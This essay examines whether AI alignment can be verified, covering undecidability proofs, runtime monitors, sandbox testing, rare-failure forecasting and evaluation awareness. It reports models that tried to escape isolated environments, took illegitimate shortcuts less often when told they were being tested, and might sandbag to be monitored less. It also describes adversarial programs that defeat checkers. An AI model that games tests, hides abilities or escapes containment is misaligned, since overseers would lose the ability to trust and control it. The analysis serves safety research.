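So a small error rate has to be an average over a set of programs. A guard that is wrong about one program in a million may be wrong about that program every time, and somebody who knows which program it is can submit it.

### Building from parts that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) take the designer's side of the argument further in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports*. They accept that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intended. They recommend building systems only from parts already proved to be aligned, and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof.

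Melo and colleagues begin with parts that always stop. A typical neural network has a finite number of layers, each of which performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, so the network always finishes. If every input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs. A checker could run the network on each one and pass the result to a judge function, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. This makes alignment decidable, though they admit that it is usually intractable. Ten characters of plain text typically take up 80 bits, and a computer that checked a billion inputs a second would need about 38 million years to try every 80-bit input.

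An easier method is to apply the judge function to each output as the system produces it, and to substitute a harmless default answer whenever the judge rejects one. The result is aligned by construction, at least by the judge's standard. If a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, for example, a judge can easily check that the answer lies between 0 and 1. A judge of medical advice or computer code would be far harder to write, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. Their method no longer requires the overseer to predict harm, but it helps only if the overseer can recognise harm in an output.

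Loops make harm harder to predict. A language model writes one fragment of text after another until it produces a marker that ends the answer. The marker might never come, so developers stop the model after a fixed number of steps. An AI agent puts the model inside a second loop, in which it acts, looks at the result and acts again. The agent may then never stop, even though each answer does, and a judge that approves each answer separately may miss their combined effect.

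Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole agent to stop. They also suggest giving the agent a utility function, a measure of how desirable each outcome is, with a penalty that grows exponentially the longer the agent runs and eventually exceeds any possible reward. They say this guarantees halting, but the guarantee assumes what they set out to verify, that the agent pursues the objective its designers gave it. The counter is the better safeguard because it works whatever objective the agent pursues.

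Even then, as they acknowledge, a system that always stops is not necessarily aligned. Stopping only means that a computer could, in principle, determine whether it is aligned.

### Finite machines and machines that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that halting machines offer no real escape. His paper is also a preprint. By an AGI he means a system that can carry out any computation and can rewrite itself without restriction. (The arguments below are from the second version, of July 2026. A third has since appeared under a new title.)

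Gumbau Mezquita grants that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. He uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem to show that no algorithm can decide, for every safety rule, whether the rule holds across all finite hardware configurations. In his view, an AGI needs this wider guarantee because it might turn itself into any of those configurations.

However, "all finite configurations" includes computers larger than the solar system. If a company limits the system to the memory in its own data centre, the number of configurations is finite and the question is decidable again. The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required, and here his argument is stronger. Chess has only about 10⁴⁴ positions, as he notes, and no computer could ever examine them all. But Melo and colleagues had already conceded this kind of intractability.

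His argument about self-modification is more original. He represents self-modification by a function, Φ, that takes the text of a program and returns the text of its next version. He assumes that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never gives any output is unsafe both before and after the change. He then uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the change preserves its status as safe or unsafe.

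From this he concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a system known to be safe now will still be safe after its next change. His own example shows why this doesn't follow. In it, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and Φ turns it into a program that answers no input except possibly 0. No program is safe after that change, so anyone who knows that a system is safe today also knows that it will be unsafe tomorrow. The only thing no algorithm can determine here is whether an arbitrary program is safe today.

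His conclusion does hold for some other kinds of self-modification. Suppose the new version starts by running a program the old version chose, and is safe only if that program halts. An overseer could know everything about the old version and still have to solve the halting problem to predict whether the new one is safe. So how much an overseer can predict depends on which changes the system can make. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting the system to a small set of permitted changes would avoid his theorem but rule out some self-improvement.

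### Whether a supervisor must be as general as the system

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a chain of AGIs, each supervising the one before it, never produces a guarantee, because the last supervisor always needs supervising too. He directs the argument at scalable oversight, the family of methods meant to let overseers judge work they could not produce or fully check unaided.

The argument depends on his premise that an adequate supervisor of a general system must itself be general. He defends it by modelling a weaker supervisor as one that sees only the system's outputs for a limited set of inputs. Such a supervisor would never find out if the system behaved perfectly on those inputs but badly on another. An examiner who always sets the same thousand questions has this problem, and it is a good objection to relying on tests alone.

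But Gumbau Mezquita's model does not allow the weaker supervisor to read the system's code. A person who searches the interpreter's text for HarmHumans learns something about infinitely many inputs, even if she could not write an interpreter. Similarly, the software that checked Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis only had to verify each step, which is much simpler than finding the proof. Gumbau Mezquita describes a similar arrangement called proof-carrying code, in which the system must attach a proof of safety before it acts. He says that the verifier remains fast, but objects that the system could not take safe actions whose proofs were too complex.

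That is a real loss of usefulness, but not of safety. The premise is plausible only if an "adequate" supervisor must decide every case correctly. By that standard, generality would not be enough either, because Turing's proof applies even to the most general computers.

The endless chain also requires every supervisor to rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita argues that supervisors must be general, but he only assumes that they modify themselves, which auditing doesn't require. A company could freeze the supervisor's program, and people could then study it for as long as they liked. The frozen supervisor might fall behind as the system it audited improved. This is a reasonable worry about the capability gap, but theorems about undecidability don't show how quickly the supervisor would fall behind.

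### Violations can be confirmed, but safety often cannot

Pérez-Acle's November 2026 preprint gives a more exact account of what watching a program can achieve. Suppose a program must never open the safe. If it does so at step 5,000, anyone can prove the violation by running the program for 5,000 steps. But a million steps without a violation don't prove that the program will always follow the rule, since it might open the safe at the next step.

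Some safe programs can be proved safe. But Pérez-Acle uses the reduction of Alfonseca and colleagues to show that no rulebook whose approvals all rest on machine-checkable evidence will approve every safe program and no unsafe one. He also shows how to write a safe program that a given rulebook must miss. The program searches for evidence that would make the rulebook approve it, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the rulebook approved the program, the search would succeed and the program would open the safe. A rulebook that approves no unsafe programs therefore cannot approve this one, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The program is safe, and only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence.

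With other rules, even violations can be impossible to confirm. Suppose a program receives one of two secret memos and must publish the same report in either case. If it has published a line in a run with one memo but nothing yet in a run with the other, it may have leaked which memo it read, or the second run may just be slower. Or suppose every customer must eventually receive an answer. A customer who has waited a year may still get one tomorrow, and answering a thousand customers does not show that the next one will be answered.

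Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to require something that a program visibly does. If a program must publish a signed statement before acting, a short record of events can show that it has complied. A prohibition is very hard to certify because it requires that the program never do something.

This result is a problem for premise 2. A simulation can provide good evidence of violations, but to show that a system will never commit one, an overseer usually needs an argument about its code, which running a copy for longer will not provide.

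### Random programs and hostile ones

Pérez-Acle also measured how often a simple test goes wrong in practice. He generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple imaginary computer, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. One of the computer's instructions was forbidden. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if it had not executed the forbidden instruction by then.

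To score the test, he needed to know which programs were really unsafe. He labelled a program only when he had conclusive evidence, for example if the program had stopped, had returned to an earlier state and so would repeat forever, or did not contain the forbidden instruction. He left the unresolved programs out of the error counts.

Only 1.6 per cent of the programs were unsafe. A test of 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but missed 30.2 per cent of those with 24. Among these longest programs, the share missed fell to 2.9 per cent with 16 steps and 0.2 per cent with 32. A test of 64 steps missed two programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical", meaning that it comes from programs that somebody has designed to cause it.

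The result depends partly on how Pérez-Acle generated the programs. They could contain only the numbers 0 to 7, and one of the simplest ways to delay a violation is to count down to it. By his formula, a program that counts down from 7 breaks the rule at step 17. A hostile programmer could start at 1,000 and delay the violation until step 2,003, and for any fixed test she could choose a number large enough to outlast it. Pérez-Acle says that his simulations do not estimate the behaviour of deployed AI agents. Developers don't pick AI systems at random from all possible sequences of instructions, and a capable system trying to pass a test might find out how long the test lasted.

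But delaying the harm works only if oversight ends with the test. Pérez-Acle lists runtime monitors among the mechanisms already in use. Such a monitor lets a program run and intercepts a forbidden operation when the program attempts it. It could easily handle HaltHarm by letting T run indefinitely and blocking HarmHumans if the program ever reached it. This would prevent the harm without requiring anyone to predict whether T would stop.

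The theorem does not rule out monitoring a program as it runs, because it is about predicting harm beforehand. The monitor's weakness is that it must recognise harmful operations. This is easy in the proof, where the harmful operation is called HarmHumans. Real systems do harm with ordinary commands, such as one that can send either an invoice or a blackmail threat.

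## Running a copy of a system without understanding it

Premise 3 is that an overseer must understand a system before she can build a simulation of it. But an overseer who has a neural network's weights can run an exact copy without understanding it, so the premise is false in her case. AI developers usually run such copies in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a system runs without affecting the outside world.

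By running the copy, testers can see exactly what the model does with the inputs they give it. Language models choose partly at random among likely continuations, so one run shows only one possible answer. But testers can repeat the run as often as they like, or keep the random numbers fixed and change one word of the input to see its effect. Nobody can do this with a human employee. Each run takes as much computing power as the same work by the original.

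It remains to be seen how much an overseer can learn from a copy that she doesn't understand.

### A program that does the opposite of its verdict

No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever do harm. In practice, however, operators stop programs after a certain time. Pérez-Acle therefore also considers a limit of T steps, and asks only whether a program opens the safe within that limit. This question is always decidable, because the overseer can run a copy for T steps and look. But his budget theorem shows that a checker that is always right must itself spend about T steps on some program, however cleverly it reads the code. ("About" allows for a constant factor that doesn't depend on T.)

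Suppose the limit is a million steps, and someone claims to have a checker that reads any program's text and always gives the right verdict within a thousand steps. A programmer can adapt the trick behind Contrary, the program that defeated Halts, to write Defiant, a program that contains the checker and can reproduce its own text. Defiant runs the checker on that text. If the verdict is "permitted", Defiant opens the safe, and if it is "forbidden", Defiant stops without doing anything. The verdict arrives long before the limit, so Defiant has time to act, and the checker is wrong in both cases.

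Only a slow checker can avoid this. If the checker needs more than a million steps, Defiant reaches the limit before getting a verdict and the safe stays shut, so "permitted" is the right answer.

Defiant is also short. The limit appears in its text only as a number, so raising it from a million to a billion adds just three digits. An overseer therefore can't tell from a program's length how long a reliable check will take.

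Pérez-Acle built an adversary of this kind for each of eight checkers and tried limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker ran the program for the whole limit and took one step more than the limit to finish. It was right about its own adversary every time, and also about 40 harmless or openly harmful test cases. The other seven were faster, and each was wrong about its own adversary at every limit. One of them ran the program for half the limit, and its adversary opened the safe two steps after the checker would have finished. Another searched the code for the forbidden operation, and another ran the program for only the square root of the limit.

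The budget theorem supports premise 2 better than the halting problem does. If an overseer needs a correct verdict on every program, no method is much faster in the worst case than running a copy. Pérez-Acle concludes that any check that is faster on every program must sometimes make a mistake or decline to answer.

It is often acceptable for a checker to decline to answer. The Linux operating system lets users add small extension programs to its core, and its verifier admits only those it can prove safe. The verifier rejects some harmless programs, but most people never notice. The theorem also doesn't cover average cases, and Defiant works only because its programmer has the checker's code. An AI system without a copy of its overseer would need another way to find out what she was about to decide.

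### How much memory a checker needs

A similar argument applies to memory. Suppose a checker has to be right about every program that uses at most m bits of memory, with no limit on time. If the checker is small enough to run inside one of these programs, somebody can write a program within the same memory limit that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. An always-correct checker must therefore use more than m bits minus an allowance that grows with the length of the checker's code. If that code is short, the checker needs about as much memory as the programs it checks.

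This result comes closer to premise 4 than any of Pérez-Acle's others, because it shows that a small overseer cannot be infallible about every larger system. But it compares memory, which is a kind of computing power, rather than capability. The bound's allowance for code length also matters, because a checker with very long code, such as a neural network with billions of weights built in, might need hardly any working memory to satisfy the bound.

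### A hundred thousand clean runs

The theorem is about a single run on a single input, but a deployed model receives inputs that nobody can list in advance, so testers run the copy on a sample of them.

If testers make 100,000 independent runs on inputs typical of real use and see no harm, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of harm in each run is at most about 3 in 100,000. If that chance is p, the probability of seeing no harm is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or roughly e^(−100,000p), which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 in 100,000. In general, N runs without harm give an upper limit of about 3/N at the same confidence level.

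If people then use the model a billion times, a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 would produce about 30,000 failures. The true rate may be zero, but the test cannot distinguish between the two rates. To lower the limit to one expected failure in a billion uses, the testers would need three billion clean runs, three times the number of uses in the deployment itself.

According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions of queries a day. A system that completes a thousand test runs without failing could still fail three million times in a billion uses.

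### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A query that has never produced dangerous instructions may still have a one in ten thousand chance of doing so, and testers with a copy of the model can estimate that chance. Jones and colleagues measure a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model shows a given behaviour in response to it. They can estimate this by submitting the same query many times or, for one particular answer, by reading the probability that the model assigns to it.

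They then look at how much worse the worst query gets as the number of queries grows. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, these scores often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger deployment.

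Suppose, for illustration, that the worst of 100 queries has one chance in nine million of eliciting the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has one chance in 3,000. Extending the straight line gives the worst of 10,000 queries a chance of about 2 per cent, and the worst of 100,000 about 14 per cent. A tester who ran each of the first thousand queries once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

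Small probabilities also add up, as with the guard that makes a mistake once in a million decisions, so a large deployment can be risky even if each query carries little risk.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86 per cent of cases. In a wider set of experiments, some of which used only 100 queries, the figure was 72 per cent. The forecast was too low about a third of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, but warn that these answers may not reflect its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

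Being right to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to delay a release, but it is far from a guarantee. The method improves mainly in scope on its precursor, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which estimated the chance that a model would produce one particular fragment of text in response to artificial prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to find very small elicitation probabilities, which could be used in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues.

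Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, because checking larger ones would have meant generating that many more queries. A forecast from a thousand queries to a billion goes a thousand times beyond that range. They also assumed that the test and deployment queries came from the same source, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

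This assumption can fail badly if a program opens the safe only when it receives a certain password. Testers who don't know the password could run a copy a billion times without seeing the safe open, and with no gradual rise in the scores to warn them. A user who knew the password could then open it on the first day of use.

### The sandbox has to imitate the world

Even if the copy is exact, the sandbox it runs in differs from the real world. This matters little for a model that only answers a question. But an AI agent that books travel acts on replies from airlines and hotels, and in a sandbox somebody has to invent those replies. After a few exchanges, the agent may be in a situation that no real customer would have created.

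Because the copy is exact, a model cannot distinguish a test from real use unless its input differs. So when a copy behaves well in the sandbox and the original behaves badly outside, the cause is a difference in their inputs.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI systems, says it is "very difficult" to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford University, adds that results vary more as testers move from single models to systems of several interacting agents.

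The sandbox must also keep the copy contained. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI's automated audits caught models that had tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data. A copy of a capable system can do as much damage as the original if it escapes, so a developer who runs one to test whether the system is dangerous takes on some of that risk.

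### Models that recognise tests

Many current models can tell that they are in a sandbox, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project of the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, tested 12 models for it. The models were shown 746 records of conversations and programming work and had to say which came from tests (413) and which from real use (333).

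The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Li and colleagues regard these scores as an upper limit on how well models tell test records from real ones unprompted, since a model that can't do so when asked is unlikely to do so otherwise. But they had to assume that the models answered honestly.

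Models can start to reason about being tested without being taught to. OpenAI found that such reasoning increased in its model o3 and in newer models during training meant to improve their capabilities. It can be frequent enough to spoil an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

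The newest models show more evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports an estimate from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's document about the model's capabilities and risks. The estimate, based on the model's internal states, is that 43 per cent of the audit records showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped something it did, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's figures may be too low. The company accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

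### Better or worse behaviour under test

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. The obvious fear is that a model behaves well only while people are watching, and there is some evidence of this. In November 2026, peralice, a user of the forum LessWrong, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and the comparison covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

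OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations in real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. Remarks about being tested appeared in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, but also in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

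The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised that they were being tested. When a model correctly guessed that it was supposed to respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose improved the results substantially, and naming a wrong one made them worse.

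This is only one safety test, and its test cases only approximately matched real ones. But together with peralice's result, it makes behaviour in the sandbox harder to interpret. If models always behaved better in tests, an overseer could treat the sandbox failure rate as a minimum, and if they always behaved worse, as a maximum. At present she can't assume either. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives little or no indication of which way, or how far, recognising tests shifts Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

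A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's risk report, as Kumari describes it, considers a model that hides a dangerous ability so that it is more likely to be released or will be monitored less. Such a model would resemble Defiant in that its behaviour would depend on the verdict it expected, but it would need only a good guess about what the checker was looking for, rather than a copy of the checker.

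### Making the sandbox more realistic

The natural remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. One technique is to take a real conversation, remove the model's last reply, and have a new model write another. But the earlier messages still carry the style of the model that wrote them. Li and colleagues found that every model in their comparison rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by other models, and the difference remained after the new model had rewritten the last nine messages.

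Agents are harder still, because the sandbox must also produce the responses of the tools they use. OpenAI warns, in the post that Infobae reports, that a model may notice inconsistencies in these responses even when the conversation itself is real. It adds that each generation of models is better at noticing them, so an environment realistic enough for one generation may be recognisably artificial to the next.

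Although copying a model takes no understanding of it, a defender of premise 3 can argue that building a sandbox the model can't recognise requires some knowledge of what it can detect, and that this becomes harder as the capability gap grows. This claim is more plausible than Nield's, and also weaker, because the overseer needs to know only which details would reveal the test, not how the model works.

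Comparing a sandbox with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is the most direct way to find out how misleading the sandbox is. OpenAI has begun to track the difference between the two. But the comparison requires a model that is already deployed and a monitor good enough to detect its failures there.

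## Whether a less capable observer can predict a more capable agent

An overseer can copy a system without comprehending it, but that leaves premise 4, that she cannot comprehend a system more capable than herself. The best-known argument for a premise like this is about chess. Suppose a novice could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. She could then play against a grandmaster by making the moves Deep Blue would make, and she would be as strong as Deep Blue. No novice is that strong, so no novice can predict Deep Blue's every move.

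*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, states as a general rule that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones where perfect play is out of reach. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who found that he could not write convincingly about minds greater than his own. In a passage quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, he recalls that the editor John Campbell rejected one such attempt, telling him that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

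### What the chess argument rules out

A novice who could predict Deep Blue's exact move in every position, in time to play it herself, could beat a grandmaster by playing those moves. Since she can't beat a grandmaster, she can't predict Deep Blue that well. But she could predict nine moves in ten, if most of them were obvious recaptures, and still lose because of the tenth. Her losing therefore doesn't show that she can't predict the other nine.

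Timing matters because, as a reader of the Arbital entry points out, a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its calculation. An overseer with a copy of the program and a fast computer could predict the moves in time, but she and the copy would together play as well as Deep Blue, so this would not be a case of a less capable observer predicting a more capable agent.

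Very simple games are an exception. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program can play better than a person who has. Even Yampolskiy counts a program that plays this game as fully controllable.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) generalizes the chess argument into a proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, he reasons, she could make the same decisions herself and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which by definition nobody is. This rules out predicting all of its decisions, but people can still predict some, such as its answer to 7 × 8 when it wants to answer correctly. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still predict better than chance.

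He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an observer's surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the observer and the agent. But in chess, surprise soon stops growing as that difference widens. If an observer gives each of 20 legal moves an equal chance, any move gives her log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of surprise, whether a club player or the best program in the world made it.

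Yampolskiy concludes from unpredictability that "100% safe AI" will always be impossible. This doesn't follow, because an observer can be sure that an action will have a certain property without knowing which action it will be. For example, if a chess program correctly checks each move against the rules before playing it, an observer can be certain that its next move will be legal.

In a variant of the proof, *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* equates more intelligence with a better model of the world, and argues that an agent with a worse model cannot accurately predict one with a better model. But a model that is worse overall can still be right about what matters for a particular prediction. A passenger may know the city much less well than her taxi driver and still predict which bridge the driver will take to the airport, because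 she knows there is only one.

The chess argument, even where it holds, is about prediction, whereas premise 4 is about comprehension. Deep Blue's programmers could not have beaten Kasparov, but they knew how the program searched for moves and what criterion it used to choose one, and they could work out how a change to either would affect its play. They comprehended a system much better at chess than they were, so premise 4 is false as a universal claim. A defender could correctly reply that nobody wrote the decision procedure of a large neural network in this way, but then the difficulty of comprehending it comes from how developers make such networks, and would remain if the network were bad at chess.

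### Predicting who will win

Chess ratings show how much an observer can predict without foreseeing any moves. Under the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, a player rated d points above her opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each expect 0.5. An advantage of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and an advantage of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Somebody who has never learned the rules of chess can therefore look up two ratings and name the likely winner.

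The favourite may still lose a single game but rarely loses a match. If no game ends in a draw and the games are independent, a player 400 points weaker than her opponent has only about one chance in a thousand of avoiding defeat in a ten-game match. As the gap between the players grows, the stronger player's moves usually become harder to predict, while the result becomes easier to predict. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty.

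A forecast of the result can be better than the forecasts of the moves that produce it. Arbital explains this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. At every turn, an observer estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. When Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she assumes that she missed a reason for it, whereas she assumes that an unlikely move by RandomBlue is a blunder. She expects Deep Blue to win because she knows that it is good at selecting moves for their chance of winning, and her list of probabilities leaves out that knowledge.

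### Knowing what the agent wants

These forecasts all depend on the stronger player trying to win. A hustler who plans to raise the stakes later will lose the first few games on purpose, so anyone who bets on him in those games because he is the stronger player will lose money.

Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win because they had written the criterion it used to choose moves. A developer who trains a neural network knows which behaviour she rewarded, but the network may have learned to pursue a different goal that earned the same rewards. If she doesn't know what the system is trying to achieve, she can infer from its capability only that it will probably succeed. Outcomes are therefore still predictable in principle, as in chess, but an overseer can't reliably predict them for a system whose aims nobody has verified.

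An overseer can still predict some things about a more capable agent. In an example from Arbital, people find an alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could recognise it as an efficient device for distributing energy without knowing what the energy was for, because energy is useful for almost any goal. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, and Yampolskiy mentions it as a reason to think some predictions about advanced AI will remain possible. But this is not very reassuring, because the overseer is afraid of precisely such a system, one that gathers energy and other resources for its own purpose.

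Limits on what a system can do also allow predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) that a novice who can't imagine all of a chess program's strategies still knows that it won't upset the board. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggests ruling out whatever would break the laws of physics. But such predictions depend on how well the observer knows what means are available to the system. For example, a tenth-century jailer would not have known to search a twentieth-century prisoner for a radio.

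Knowing a system's goal roughly may not be enough to predict what it will do. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that the more capable an agent is, the more accurately people must know its goal. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to improve its customer ratings. A weak agent might answer complaints faster, as the company intended. A stronger one might write fake reviews. High ratings were never the same as good service, but the difference did little harm until an agent could exploit it.

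### Whether prediction comes before alignment

In an essay for a competition run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that prediction is a more basic problem than alignment. They say people must know whether a system's behaviour will tend to lead to acceptable outcomes in order to make it safe, and they call finding this out the prediction problem.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether people can know an AI's goals without first predicting its behaviour. They are responding to the objection that nobody needs to foresee the moves of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, because it is enough to know that it is trying to win. They consider three possibilities for what a goal, or utility function, might be. It might be a summary of behaviour, as when we say that rabbits like carrots because they tend to eat them, but then people have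 to know the behaviour first. It might be something the system learned in training, but a robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze may turn out to like red, and may paint the floor red when somebody gives it a pot of paint. Or engineers might build the goal in directly, which would solve the problem, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a "technological fantasy" for the kinds of system that companies are building.

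Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case is convincing partly because they use "prediction" so broadly that it covers any good reason to expect acceptable behaviour, whether from tests, the system's internal workings or a proof. In this sense, anyone who knows that a system is aligned has already made a prediction about it. But the chess argument does not rule out predictions like this one, which are about outcomes, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that safety does not require people to predict every output.

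They therefore need a separate argument that even this kind of prediction may be impossible. The argument assumes that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If a simple procedure could predict whether a certain AI would act safely, a sufficiently intelligent AI could run it on itself and learn the result of its own deliberation in advance. Since this contradicts the assumption, they conclude that no such procedure exists.

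The example of the legal move shows the flaw in this argument. The chess program can establish before it starts searching that its move will be legal, but it still has to do the whole search to find the move. Similarly, an AI could know that its decision will be safe without knowing what it will decide. The argument works at most for an AI that decides whether to do harm by weighing reasons for and against, and an overseer would have good grounds for rejecting such a system anyway.

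Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that their argument does not rule out probabilistic predictions, since people often know with some confidence what they will decide. But they argue that when human survival is at stake, a probability is useful only if it comes with a proven margin of error. They doubt that an overseer could obtain one, partly because they think Conant and Ashby's theorem requires the overseer's model to have the same structure as the AI. The theorem does not support this doubt, because it requires only a mapping from the system's states to the overseer's responses. Their demand for a proven margin of error is more reasonable, and the forecasts of rare failures by Jones and colleagues would not meet it, because they came with measured errors but no guarantee.

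Kuhn later restated the case in *taming the fire of intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One reader replied that the impossibility of guarantees was old news and that most people in the field had given up on guarantees long ago. Another objected that "inherently unsafe" relies on a definition of safety that the post never gives. Kuhn answered that his main point was that talk of aligning an AI's values hides the need to predict what it will do. He added that training a model on human feedback should not make anyone more confident in it, because nobody can know in advance whether the training will work.

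This goes too far, because if a model refuses dangerous requests much more often after such training, people have learned something about how it will respond to similar requests. Kuhn's warning is justified for situations unlike those in the training or the tests, where the refusals don't show how the model will behave.

### Approving a successor without predicting it

Instead of predicting a system's individual decisions, an overseer could prove that all of them will have some property. Researchers have studied this approach mainly for AI systems that improve themselves, because an AI that designs a more capable successor is in the same position as a human overseer. In a 2015 report, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, call reasoning about such a successor Vingean reflection. According to the abstract in MIRI's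 *New report* (2015), the agent has to reason about its successors in abstract terms, because an agent that could predict their actions in detail would already be as smart as they are.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with two main parts. The suggester, which is clever but not fully trusted, proposes an action and supplies a formal proof that the expected result is at least as good as that of a default action, such as doing nothing. The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action; otherwise, it takes the default. As long as everything the proof system can prove is true, the agent never does worse in expectation than the default.

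The verifier can be far simpler than the suggester, as in proof-carrying code. This arrangement would therefore let a less capable system control a more capable one, if people could state the required theorem precisely enough for the suggester to prove it.

Suppose the agent now considers replacing itself with a new version of the same design. It cannot list the new version's future actions, but it can reason that the new version will depart from its default only when it has a valid proof that doing so is no worse. To conclude that these actions will in fact be no worse, the agent must also establish that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same proof system, the agent has to trust its own system, and a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this.

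### Why a proof system cannot vouch for itself

Löb's theorem concerns any proof system, T, that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. For any statement S, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T can also prove S itself.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) gives a proof that uses a self-referring sentence, L: "If T proves L, then S is true."

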